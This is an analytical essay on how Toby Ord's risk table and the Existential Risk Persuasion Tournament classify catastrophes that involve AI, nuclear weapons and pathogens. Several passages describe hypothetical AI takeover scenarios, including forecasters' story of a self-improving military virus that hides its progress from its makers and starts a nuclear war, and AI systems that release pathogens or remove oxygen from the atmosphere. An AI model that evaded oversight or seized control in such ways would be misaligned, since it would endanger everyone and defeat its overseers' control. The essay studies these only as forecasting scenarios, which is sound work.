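In case 3, an AI warning system makes an error and leaders order a strike. Ord's book treats false alarms as part of the nuclear danger, including an incident in 1979 when American command centres mistook a simulated Soviet attack for a real one. A machine-learning system that made the same mistake would be a new source of false alarms. The case would also fall outside the 10% for AI, since the system is not more intelligent than humanity. Case 5 is simpler because no AI system does anything wrong and the catastrophe is an ordinary nuclear war between rival states.

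Case 2, in which people use AI to make and spread a pathogen, is the difficult one to classify. These people are the attackers Ord worries about in the pandemic row, and an estimate for the next hundred years should allow for whatever tools they will have. But his book also lists the deliberate misuse of "extremely powerful" AI among the threats from AI, which suggests that the classification depends on how capable the tool is. An attack with a chatbot's help would go under pandemics, while an attack planned by a superhuman system could go under either heading.

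An AI-enabled pandemic could also be missing from both estimates, if Ord left misuse out of the 10% for unaligned AI and based the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics on biotechnology without advanced AI. The row for unforeseen risks would not cover it, because he had foreseen this one. He justified that row by noting that people 50 or 100 years ago would have struggled to name today's greatest risks.

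| Test case | Most likely row | Competing claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncontrolled AI spreads a pathogen | Unaligned AI | Engineered pandemics, if the outbreak is what makes the AI system unstoppable |
| 2. People use AI to make and spread one | Engineered pandemics | Unaligned AI, if the tool is extremely powerful |
| 3. AI warning error leads to a nuclear strike | Nuclear war | Unaligned AI, on Aird's second or fifth reading |
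| 4. Uncontrolled AI brings about a nuclear exchange | Unaligned AI | Nuclear war, on the row's literal wording |
| 5. AI rivalry leads to nuclear war | Nuclear war | Unaligned AI, on a loose version of Aird's fifth reading |

The uncertainty about case 2 matters more than the uncertainty about cases 3 and 5. If Ord moved the whole nuclear row to AI, the AI row would rise only from 10% to 10.1%. The engineered pandemic row is more than three percentage points, and attacks with an AI system's help could be a large part of it.

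### Risks and risk factors

Ord distinguishes existential *risks* from existential *risk factors*. As he explained to Wiblin and colleagues, an existential risk is a threat that could itself destroy humanity's potential, such as an asteroid. A risk factor raises the total risk by making other catastrophes more likely, whether or not it could destroy that potential itself. To measure a factor, he imagines removing it from the coming century and asks how far the total risk would fall.

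Ord's main example is war between great powers. He guessed that removing any chance of it would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, because states could cooperate better and would build fewer weapons. His total is 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. The entire nuclear row is only 0.1 points, so at least 1.6 points must come from other rows. Ord must therefore think great-power war is dangerous mostly because it raises other risks, such as those from AI and engineered pandemics.

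This approach handles Case 5 well. If rivalry over AI leads to a nuclear war, the deaths stay in the nuclear row. The rivalry itself is not a catastrophe, so it goes on a separate list of factors, which can also account for other harm it causes, such as developers neglecting safety to finish first. The danger the race adds is the difference between the total risk with it and without it.

Case 3 is harder to classify. In the earlier invented example, AI raises the chance of nuclear war from 4% to 5%. If 2% of these wars destroy humanity's potential, as Ord estimated, AI adds 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000, to existential risk. Ord could leave those points in the nuclear row and list AI warning systems as a factor. But the definitions don't require this, because AI is also a risk, and someone could argue that a war caused by an AI error is one way AI destroys humanity's potential. To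 exclude that reading, Ord would need a further rule that a system which only misinforms people counts as a factor. His calculation of the 10% suggests such a rule, but it doesn't follow from the distinction between risks and factors.

Ord treats climate change as both a direct existential risk and a risk factor. He put the direct risk at 1 in 1,000 and guessed that climate change adds between 0.1% and 1% as a factor, mainly by straining governments and international relations. AI could also have two such estimates. The table lists only direct risks, so the nuclear and pandemic rows include any risk AI adds to them but don't show it separately.

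The button does not prevent double counting either, and Ord acknowledged that risk factors overlap and need not add to one. If the attackers in case 2 need both an AI system and advanced biotechnology, removing either would stop them, so the whole attack counts toward both factors. This causes no problem unless someone adds the two figures together or compares them with the table's rows as shares of one total.

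The result of pressing the button is clearer in case 1. Removing the AI system prevents the catastrophe, but removing engineered pathogens might not if the system could use another weapon. This is a good reason to classify case 1 by cause, but a weaker one if a pathogen is the only weapon that would work.

### Ord's later statements

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reviewed how climate, nuclear, pandemic and AI risks had changed since he wrote the book. He gave no new probabilities, repeating the book's estimates of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. He explained that he had rounded these, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had "moved that far". He thought nuclear risk had risen and saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI.

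The talk shows more clearly which row each danger belongs in. Ord discussed AI's effect on biology under pandemics. He said that AlphaFold, DeepMind's AI system, had predicted the structures of 200 million proteins, whereas biologists had determined only about 50,000 by the time he wrote the book. He thought this had no direct effect on existential risk, but that faster progress in biology could leave people less time to anticipate new dangers.

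He was more concerned that language models could teach malicious people how to engineer and release a pathogen. He said this would increase "the risk from bioterrorism" unless developers removed the ability from future systems. But he did not consider it a qualitative change, because biotechnology was already becoming available to people with less skill and simpler laboratories. He had made that argument in 2020 without mentioning AI, when he told Wiblin and colleagues that students could use some new genetic techniques about a year after their invention. In his view, language models speed up a trend his pandemic estimate already included. This is the clearest evidence that he would put an ordinary version of case 2 in the pandemic row.

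He attributed the increase in nuclear risk to the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the likely growth of arsenals once the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in early 2026, and a collapse in funding for work on arms control. He didn't mention AI, which shows that he didn't consider its use in warning systems one of the most important changes, but not which risk he would have counted it under.

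In the AI part of the talk, Ord worried that a race between the largest technology companies would push laboratories into riskier releases and make it harder for them to stop if a system looked dangerous. He also described American export controls on advanced chips, meant to slow China's progress, as a sign of serious intent to control access to computing power. He did not connect either development to nuclear war, so the talk doesn't change how case 5 is classified. It does show that he thinks rivalry can raise the risk in the AI row, as one would expect of a risk factor.

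He also acknowledged that the most advanced AI systems had changed. Language models are not inherently agents, so the scenario he had focused on in the book did not directly apply to them, although he expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of them. The AI row stayed at 1 in 10 despite this change, so a reader in 2024 could reasonably have wondered whether the estimate still referred mainly to an AI system seizing control or had come to include more of the "other threats".

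The published summary of *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast episode with Ord, is slightly harder to reconcile with how he divided the risks in his 2024 talk. It lists the use of AI to develop bioweapons as an AI risk, alongside autonomous military systems, power grabs by people and economic disempowerment, which would put case 2 under AI. The talk is better evidence of how he divides the risks, because a summary of a conversation about AI will naturally describe everything in it as an AI risk, and this one may not have been written with the rows of his table in mind.

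## The wording of the tournament's questions

Ord could decide for himself what each row of his table covered, but the 169 forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had to work out from the wording of each question where one risk ended and the next began.

Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the tournament's participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's introduction to its series of posts, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, reverses the two numbers, as does Hadshar's post on the AI forecasts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.

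The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. Later they joined teams, discussed the questions, and wrote shared summaries of the arguments. The medians for the main questions come from the final stage, after people had seen one another's forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Few succeeded, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, even though participants could earn money for persuading others.

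The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports known outcomes for 38 of the 172 questions, all short-term. Accuracy was harder to reward for dates after 2030, so the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the people whose predictions came closest got the highest scores. If the two groups' medians on a question were 3% and 0.4%, someone who predicted 4% and 0.5% would score better than someone who predicted 20% and 10%, whatever either of them believed about the risk.

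Hadshar cited evidence that people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts also forecast short-run events well, but nobody knows whether that holds over decades. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and Hadshar thought this might only mean that superforecasters are a small social group who talk to each other a lot.

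Reciprocal scoring also affects how people handle an ambiguous question. To predict other participants' answers on AI, a participant had to guess whether the others would count a pathogen that an AI system released. The best prediction follows the usual reading of the question, even if the participant thinks that reading is wrong. Because a numerical forecast doesn't show how the forecaster read the question, participants could learn the usual reading only if somebody wrote it down.

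### The medians for 2100

| Question | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.05% | n/a | 0.0043% | n/a |
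| Total from any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

For non-anthropogenic causes, Hadshar gave only the superforecasters' medians. The institute asked for the total in a separate question instead of calculating it from the rows above, so a participant's rows did not have to fit their total.

In the expert columns, different specialists answered different rows. About 30 AI experts answered the AI row, 13 nuclear experts the nuclear row, and only seven biorisk experts the two pathogen rows. The medians in the last column rank engineered pathogens above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction. This is hard to reconcile with Williams's report that every type of expert group in the tournament ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear risk. Comparing rows is safer in the superforecaster columns, because mostly the same people answered each row.

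### One verb for an agent and a weapon

In the extinction question on AI, which Hadshar quoted, participants gave the chance that "artificial intelligence will cause human extinction" or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute quoted the matching nuclear question in its post on nuclear risk. That question also uses the verb "cause", but its subject is "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons".

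Neither post defines "cause". Both refer readers to the tournament's full report for the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a question resolves as true. Williams cites pages 129 and 130 for the details of the two main pathogen questions, and a reader's comment on Hadshar's post cites page 132 for the AI background material. The quoted wording does not explicitly assign an AI-started war or an AI-released pathogen to one question, but the detailed criteria might, so any placement based on the quoted wording is provisional.

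The two questions overlap when read literally. If an uncontrolled AI system caused a nuclear exchange that left 3,000 people alive, both AI and incidents involving nuclear weapons would have caused the population collapse, so the answer to both questions would be yes.

In the tournament's questions, "cause" can include indirect causes. The institute reports that disagreement about nuclear winter did much to drive disagreement about nuclear risk, so participants were counting people who would starve in the cold years after a war, though hunger would be the immediate cause of those deaths. If a nuclear war can count as the cause of those deaths, an AI system that brings about a nuclear attack can count as the cause of the deaths that follow. The nuclear question on catastrophe gives some support to a narrower reading, in which the cause is whatever directly killed people, because it has nuclear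 incidents as "the cause of death" for more than 10% of humans, and in ordinary speech a cause of death is a disease or an injury. But that reading would leave the AI question covering almost nothing, as with the 2008 survey's AI row.

The subject of the AI question is also broad: the tournament used only the term "artificial intelligence", whereas the 2008 survey used "superintelligent AI" and Ord used "unaligned artificial intelligence". The tournament's term covers both a missile-warning program and a chatbot that explains laboratory methods.

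Participants may not have read the question so broadly. One of them, commenting on Hadshar's post, recalled that the question's documentation included Ord's 10% and a similar estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and suspected that many people had anchored on them. Another reader, who counted seven earlier estimates in the background material, four of them exactly 5%, also worried about anchoring. Both were concerned about the size of the forecasts, but the documentation could also have influenced their scope. Ord's figure covers systems more intelligent than humanity, and Carlsmith's covers systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, so a forecaster who started from either number would have been adjusting an estimate of AI takeover.

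The designers were visibly more careful with the nuclear questions. They avoided the phrase "nuclear war" so that nobody would have to decide which uses of nuclear weapons amount to war, and they meant to include use by terrorists. This removes the boundary between nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, which the 2008 survey listed in two overlapping rows. They left out power plant accidents, dirty bombs, weapons tests and accidental detonations, which their experts did not consider plausible causes of catastrophe. A footnote distinguishes an accidental detonation from an intentional one "in response to a false alarm, as in the 1983 Petrov incident". This settles half of case 3, since the deaths count as nuclear when leaders order a strike because a warning system was wrong. It leaves open whether the deaths also count under AI if the warning system used it.

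In the survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100, without specifying a cause, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labour, or that transform the world as profoundly. Hadshar compared the answers with the same people's forecasts for extinction caused by AI and concluded that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate when they assume AGI.

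| Group | Extinction caused by AI, no assumption | Extinction, assuming AGI by 2070 | Tournament median for extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% | 1% |
| Experts | 2% | 6% | 6% |

The second column adds AGI to the first column's question and drops the words "artificial intelligence will cause", so as worded it includes asteroids and ordinary nuclear wars. Its figures are identical to the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause, which were not conditional on AGI. The match could be a coincidence, because the two sets of medians come from somewhat different groups of people, and respondents who had just read a sentence about AGI were probably thinking mostly of AI. Even so, some or all of the quadrupling might come from no longer naming AI as the cause.

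The institute paid closer attention to overlap in a 2023 follow-up project. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues worded a set of long-term AI outcomes to be mutually exclusive, but the wording did not separate those outcomes from nuclear war or pandemics.

### Pathogens in a separate survey

The main tournament included two questions about a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, one for genetically engineered pathogens and one for all others. Superforecasters gave median probabilities of 4% for engineered pathogens and 3.63% for others, while biorisk experts gave 10.25% and 8.14%. Because of concern about information hazards, the institute asked about the death of 10% of humanity and about extinction only in surveys before and after the tournament, and it did not ask for reasons.

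This precaution is easy to defend, but it removed the evidence of how people classified cases 1 and 2. Nobody had to explain whether an engineered pandemic started by an AI system was part of their 0.8% or their 3%. All 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts completed the first survey, but only 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed the second, which supplied the medians in the table.

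Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction by engineered pathogens fell by an order of magnitude, and their median for natural pathogens fell just as far. It seems more likely that they had come to think it very hard for any disease to kill everybody than that months of discussing AI, among other things, had led them to move AI-released pathogens from the pathogen row to the AI row. Such a move would not explain the drop for natural pathogens. Williams confirmed that the changes do not come from people dropping out.

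The label "natural" is also slightly misleading. Williams described the two categories as genetically engineered and non-genetically engineered pathogens, so the classification does not depend on who released them. If a terrorist group or an uncontrolled AI system stole a sample of unmodified smallpox and spread it, the deaths would belong in the row that the institute's tables call "natural pathogens". A forecaster who looked only at the label could easily leave those deaths out of both rows.

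The tournament's designers probably also separated natural pathogens from "non-anthropogenic causes", and the forecasters probably followed that distinction. One reader of the institute's announcement supposed instead that non-anthropogenic extinction could include pandemics. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe was 1% for natural pathogens and 0.05% for all non-anthropogenic causes. If the second category included the first, its probability could hardly be twenty times lower, even allowing for the different sets of respondents. Hadshar also matched the non-anthropogenic question with Ord's total for natural risk, which leaves out pandemics. The extinction medians, 0.0043% for non-anthropogenic causes and 0.0018% for natural pathogens, would fit either reading.

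### An AI system as an actor

Four more questions in the main tournament were about biological weapons. Participants forecast how many attacks would kill more than 1,000 people, and how many would kill more than 100,000, separately for state and non-state actors. The medians for 2050 were as follows.

| Expected attacks by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| State actor, more than 1,000 deaths | 1 | 1.4 |
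| Non-state actor, more than 1,000 deaths | 1 | 2 |
| State actor, more than 100,000 deaths | 0.15 | 0 |
| Non-state actor, more than 100,000 deaths | 0.038 | 0 |

The institute defined a non-state actor as any individual, group of individuals or organisation not directly and officially affiliated with a recognised government. An AI system that nobody controls is not clearly an individual, a group or an organisation. Williams raised the possibility that an AI system's deliberate release of a pathogen would not count as the act of a non-state actor. It would not be a state's act either, so neither of the two questions would cover it.

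The size of the gap depends on whether the AI system uses people to carry out the attack. If it hires a technician to open the vial, as Ord's imagined system might, the attack counts under the non-state question because a person with no government affiliation carried it out. A strict reader might reply that the technician was a tool and the AI system was the attacker. Only a release without human accomplices, such as one through a fully automated laboratory, clearly falls outside the question. An attack by a system that escaped from a military laboratory would be even harder to classify, because the government owns the system but did not order the attack.

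Williams mentioned the gap to explain a puzzle in the forecasts. Biorisk experts thought a catastrophe from engineered pathogens was nearly four times as likely as superforecasters did, but the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for specific routes to one, such as attacks and laboratory leaks. For attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, the experts' medians were lower than the superforecasters'. Williams suggested that either people were not connecting their overall estimates with their estimates for each route, or the experts had in mind routes that the questions did not cover, such as release by an AI system.

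If the second explanation is right, these experts classified case 1 by means, counting it under engineered pathogens. The evidence for this explanation is weak. The questions about attacks end in 2050 and the catastrophe question runs to 2100, so an expert who expected most of the danger after 2050 could give both answers without thinking of AI. The zeros are also odd as expected numbers, since an expert who saw even a small chance of such an attack should have answered with a small fraction. Some may have given the most likely number of attacks instead. We also can't infer much about the experts' reasoning from the median of only seven answers.

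A nuclear question with a shorter horizon has the same difficulty. The institute asked who would be the first, by 2030, to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed adversary or its treaty ally. The possible answers were nine named countries, another state, a non-state actor, or nobody. Superforecasters gave Russia 1%, non-state actors 0.02% and nobody 97.3%. In case 4, an uncontrolled AI system might break into one country's command system and fire its missiles. A judge could name the country that owned the missiles, or could treat the AI system as a non-state actor. Only one answer is allowed, so the event can't be counted twice, but the list does not settle which answer is correct.

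### Counting part of an event

The question on laboratory leaks handled uncertain causes differently. Participants forecast how many times a pathogen that escaped from a laboratory would kill at least 1,000 people by 2050. An outbreak's origin may stay disputed for years, as with Covid, so the institute planned to ask a panel of experts about every outbreak of that size. If the panel gives a 30% chance that the pathogen came from a laboratory, the outbreak counts as 0.3 events.

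The superforecasters' median was 0.68 events, and the biorisk experts' was 0.5. These are expected counts, not probabilities. Three outbreaks that the panel rated at 50%, 15% and 3% would add up to 0.68 even if none of them was confirmed as a leak.

The same method could divide an outbreak between AI and other causes. Suppose investigators think it 30% likely that an AI system released a pathogen on purpose and 70% likely that people did. The AI row would get 0.3 of an event and a row for human attacks would get 0.7, so the outbreak would be counted only once. The method might also help with case 2, where it is often hard to tell whether the attackers would have failed without AI, because a panel could estimate the probability that they would have.

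It would do much less for case 3. Even if the panel knew exactly what the warning system reported, what the leader believed and who gave the order, its members could still disagree about whether AI caused the war. A figure of 30% would then measure opinion about the meaning of "cause", and another panel with the same facts could reasonably say 80%. The method also needs a panel, which could meet after a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity but probably not after an XPT extinction.

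### The five cases under this wording

| Test case | AI questions | Nuclear questions | Engineered pathogen questions (surveys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncontrolled AI spreads a pathogen | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. People use AI to make and spread one | Arguable | No | Yes |
| 3. AI warning error leads to a nuclear strike | Arguable | Yes | No |
| 4. Uncontrolled AI brings about a nuclear exchange | Yes | Yes | No |
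| 5. AI rivalry leads to nuclear war | Doubtful | Yes | No |

Every case fits in a row that names the weapon or the pathogen, so none is left out as long as the surveys count as part of the tournament. Even without the surveys, an AI-enabled pandemic that killed more than 10% of humanity would have counted in the main question with the 1% threshold.

Whether cases 2 and 3 count depends on how much an AI system must contribute before it has "caused" the result. A system that designed the pathogen and planned its release would qualify on most readings, but one that answered a few questions a textbook could have answered would not. Case 5 requires an even looser reading, in which a technology counts as causing the results of competition over it.

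Case 4 is complicated if the AI system launched the weapons itself, because no human intended the detonations and the institute excluded accidental detonations. But the institute excluded them because its experts did not think accidental detonations could plausibly kill 10% of humanity, and that reason does not apply if an AI system deliberately launches hundreds of missiles.

If participants followed the wording literally, anyone who feared an AI takeover would have had a reason to raise their nuclear and pathogen forecasts along with their AI forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people with higher estimates for AI risk tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risk. Either double counting or a pessimistic temperament could explain this correlation.

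## What tournament forecasters counted

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, said that participants got about three pages defining an AI-caused catastrophe. That definition shows what the forecasts counted only if forecasters followed it, and the best evidence of how they read the AI questions is their teams' shared summaries, called rationales. Of the nine teams Hadshar quoted by number on the two AI questions, six mentioned nuclear dangers and five mentioned pathogens.

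The Forecasting Research Institute warned that some forecasters contributed to the rationales more often than others, and that arguments nobody wrote down could still have influenced forecasts. One participant, in a comment quoted under Hadshar's post, recalled that only about a third of the group had joined the discussion. A rationale can therefore show that somebody on a team had a scenario in mind, but not how many people did or what probability they gave it.

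### Pathogens and warheads in the AI answers

Team 336 reported that many forecasters had cited a "super pathogen" that an AI system might develop or release, by accident or on purpose (case 1). Team 343 was doubtful because making a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence. It thought it unclear whether anyone could build and deploy one that killed 10% of humanity, especially without the victims' cooperation. Although the teams disagreed about how likely the event was, both discussed it as something the AI question covered.

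Forecasters also discussed Case 3, the false warning. Team 337 argued that armed forces adopt new technologies they don't understand and are overconfident about their own abilities, so the chance of AI leading to nuclear war was growing. Team 338 noted that militaries want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack, and said they might bring AGI into the decision because they wrongly believed it was less likely to launch by mistake. AGI would be far more capable than a warning program, but the accident would be much the same.

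In Team 341's story, a badly supervised military programme builds "Stuxnet II", a computer virus that improves itself and hides its progress. In a test, its makers tell it to take over industrial control systems and start a nuclear war against a hostile government. It passes, decides to prove itself in a real situation, and attacks on 1 May, using the military parades as cover. The story is closest to case 4, because people chose the target but nobody ordered the attack.

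Team 340 read the question most broadly and included narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks). It saw danger wherever people use such systems in areas that already carry catastrophic risk, naming war, nuclear material and pathogens. On that reading, cases 2 and 3 belong in the AI answer, although the question's wording left both arguable. This reading differs greatly from the AI takeover scenarios behind Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates, which participants had in their background material. But team 341 recorded the argument that a disaster big enough for the extinction question would probably require AGI. Two forecasters who both answered 2% may therefore have been thinking of quite different events.

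None of the quoted passages describes a war caused by rivalry over AI, like the one in case 5. Team 342 came closest when it considered whether AI might make nuclear first strikes more feasible, but it added that AI might instead make them less feasible or leave nuclear deterrence largely unchanged. The team also said that swarms of killer drones could wipe out the civilians in an area, but so could existing explosives, and that AI that helped develop bioweapons might also help develop countermeasures.

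Team 342's argument shows an asymmetry between the two questions. A nuclear war caused by AI can count toward both answers, but a forecaster who thinks AI will prevent some nuclear wars can reflect that only by lowering their nuclear answer.

Other forecasters doubted that people would let AI control the weapons. Members of team 341 with lower forecasts expected that nobody would give an AI system sole discretion over them. Team 344 argued that faster decisions would bring no benefit because nuclear warfare already involves long delays, and that an AI system might misinterpret its sensors. Whoever made this argument evidently regarded a war started by misread sensors as a risk from AI, but one that people would have the sense to avoid. Hadshar quoted no sceptic who argued that a pandemic or nuclear war belongs under a different question, which suggests that these teams generally read the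 AI question as covering disasters with a biological or nuclear weapon.

The overlap was probably smaller for extinction. Team 341 expected an AI system to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive only if it converted the earth's matter into something like computing hardware, or saw humanity as a threat to its existence. Team 338 suggested that a system might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal corroding, and team 343 suggested that it might cool the planet to suit its servers. No other question in the tournament covered deaths like these. Several teams also thought pathogens and warheads would leave survivors in remote places.

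The superforecasters' medians are consistent with this. Their figure for extinction by AI was about 38 times their figure for extinction by engineered pathogens, which was 0.01%. Most of them either expected any AI-caused extinction to happen by means other than a pathogen or did not count AI-released pathogens when answering the question about pathogens.

### AI in the nuclear answers

Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute picked out the most frequent and influential arguments from the rationales for the nuclear forecasts. The main disagreements were about nuclear winter, the base rate (how often such events have happened), and how much weight to give near misses. Forecasters most often mentioned a scenario in which Russia used nuclear weapons after a defeat in Ukraine or a threat to Vladimir Putin's regime. In their summary, AI appears only in a list of further uncertainties, which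 includes how transformative AI would affect nuclear risk. Some teams may have said more about AI, since a summary of the most common arguments would leave out rare ones.

Forecasters' methods help explain why AI is so much less prominent here. Most forecasters put the base rate of nuclear catastrophe at zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10% of humans. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. No AI system has started a nuclear war, so anyone who extrapolated from history would have left such wars out unless they adjusted the result afterwards. Some listed past near misses and estimated the chance that each would have ended in war. That method includes false alarms, but at the rate older warning systems produced them.

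AI-started nuclear war came up under both questions, in detail under one and barely under the other. Forecasters could therefore have counted it twice, but this doesn't prove that any individual did. Suppose two members of a team each gave such a war a 1% chance, and one included it only in their AI answer and the other only in their nuclear answer. The team's rationales would mention it under both questions, though neither person had counted it twice. A forecaster could also describe a scenario at length and give it almost no probability, so the detail in Team 341's story about the virus doesn't show how likely its members thought it was.

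The wording allows a forecaster to include the same war in both answers, so it is a mistake to add the two answers or treat them as separate risks.

Few participants probably checked their answers for overlap. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, quoted in a reader's comment on Hadshar's post, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant remembered people giving a higher probability that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is contradictory. People who missed a contradiction within one question probably did not compare their AI and nuclear answers.

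### The biorisk puzzle

The pathogen forecasts suggest that some forecasters had AI in mind. Biorisk experts gave high overall estimates but more ordinary ones for particular routes, a mismatch that is clearest when the forecasts are compared side by side.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by any pathogen | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 |
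| Engineered pathogen kills more than 10% of humans | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humans | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
| Attacks with more than 1,000 deaths, state and non-state | 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Laboratory leaks with at least 1,000 deaths | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, state and non-state | 0.188 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows show the expected number of events by 2050. The attack figures are sums of the separate medians for state and non-state attackers. The experts also expected fewer official declarations of an international health emergency.

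Williams offered two explanations for the 2.2-percentage-point gap between the groups' forecasts of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens: inconsistent answers and unlisted routes, such as release by an AI system. Release by an AI system could plausibly be large enough to explain the gap. The tournament's AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe. If the biorisk experts held similar views, AI-released pathogens would have to make up less than a fifth of that 12% to close the gap.

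The arguments about biological weapons that Williams reported are also about human attackers. Many forecasters saw little strategic value in such weapons because nobody can aim a disease at a chosen target and there are easier ways to kill people. The first reason would not deter an AI system, which can't catch the disease and has no population to protect. Forecasters who reasoned this way had probably left AI out of their attack forecasts. That doesn't mean the experts added it to their overall estimates.

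A third explanation, which does not involve AI, is that the groups agreed about how often outbreaks would happen but not about how bad they could get. Suppose both expect 0.6 laboratory leaks with at least 1,000 deaths. If one group thinks one in 300 such leaks becomes a global catastrophe and the other thinks one in 60 does, leaks add about 0.2 percentage points to the first group's overall estimate and about 1 point to the second's. Williams quoted a team that disagreed about how difficult it would be to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus, which could easily produce such a difference.

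This explanation fits the forecasts for non-engineered pathogens better than AI release does, at least at the 1% threshold. The experts' median probability that such a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity was also over twice the superforecasters'. An AI system could release an existing disease, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. At the 10% threshold, however, the experts' median for these pathogens was slightly lower than the superforecasters', which neither explanation predicts.

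The sample may be too small to support any of them. Of the 14 biorisk experts who began the tournament, eight were graduate students. Only seven of the experts' forecasts were recorded for catastrophe and seven for extinction, so each median is one person's forecast, the fourth highest. Eleven of the 14 biological questions in the main tournament were optional, so different rows of the table may come from different experts.

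The experts were not typical of their field either, since the institute had recruited some of them through organisations that work on existential risk. It told a reader that it would expect them to be more worried than attendees of the Global Health Security Conference. Track records don't show whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters, because *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions with known answers.

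### Why high answers went together

Overlap between the questions could explain why the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' forecasts of AI, biological and nuclear risk were "highly correlated across topics". Suppose two forecasters agree that people have a 4% chance of starting a nuclear catastrophe, but the first puts the chance that an uncontrolled AI system starts one at 0.1% and the second puts it at 2%. If these possibilities are mutually exclusive and both forecasters follow the wording literally, they answer 4.1% and 6% on the nuclear question, and the second also gives a higher answer on AI.

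Karger suggested a different reason to Rodriguez and Harris. People may disagree about how fragile the world is, including whether regulators generally respond well to new dangers, and someone who expects institutions to fail will worry about every risk. He described a later project in which 22 people with very high or very low estimates of AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and hardly converged, partly, he thought, because their worldviews differed fundamentally. Shared reading may also matter. The effective altruism movement takes all three risks seriously, and according to a commenter on Hadshar's post, 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

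Some of the correlation may come from forecasters' habits with small numbers. A person who rarely writes anything below 1% and a person comfortable with 0.001% will give very different answers to every question, even if they are equally worried. Karger said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. The same commenter noted that the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the institute changed the question's format and examples.

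The risks may also depend on one another. In the later project, people worried about AI said that a war between major powers by 2030 would greatly change their estimates of AI risk. Karger thought this might be because a war would speed up investment in AI, perhaps through something like the Manhattan Project. More powerful AI might then increase biological risk, he thought. He was describing how one risk could increase another, not which question should count the deaths. Someone who believes in such a chain has good reason to give high estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, even if they count each catastrophe only once.

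The tournament's question about non-anthropogenic causes could help to separate these explanations. An AI system can't cause a supervolcanic eruption, so overlap between the categories wouldn't explain why people with higher AI estimates also gave higher non-anthropogenic ones, if they did. General pessimism or habits in estimating small probabilities would. Hadshar reported that, among both experts and superforecasters, those who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction, which also points to differences between people.

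One comparison fits overlap slightly better. The tournament's general existential risk experts gave nuclear weapons a higher chance of causing extinction than the nuclear experts did (0.7% against 0.55%), but a lower chance of causing a catastrophe (7.24% against 8%). People might well answer this way if they imagined an AI system starting the war and then killing the survivors, or if they were just more pessimistic about survival after a nuclear war. Each group also had only about 14 members.

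The rationales for the nuclear forecasts are better evidence that overlap is not the main explanation. If fear of AI had raised many of these forecasts, the high forecasters should have mentioned it. One team wrote that these forecasters gave more weight to Cold War near misses and to the failings of the leaders involved.

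## Forecasting questions that state the cause, the weapon or both

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute ran several studies with narrower questions. One covered deaths from nuclear weapons regardless of how the war began, two covered catastrophes caused by AI, and one covered how much particular AI abilities would raise the risk of an epidemic. The classification of the five test cases differs from study to study.

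### Nuclear deaths from any cause

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The survey asked for the chance that "one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons" would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median answer was 5% for experts, 1% for superforecasters and 10% for a sample of the American public.

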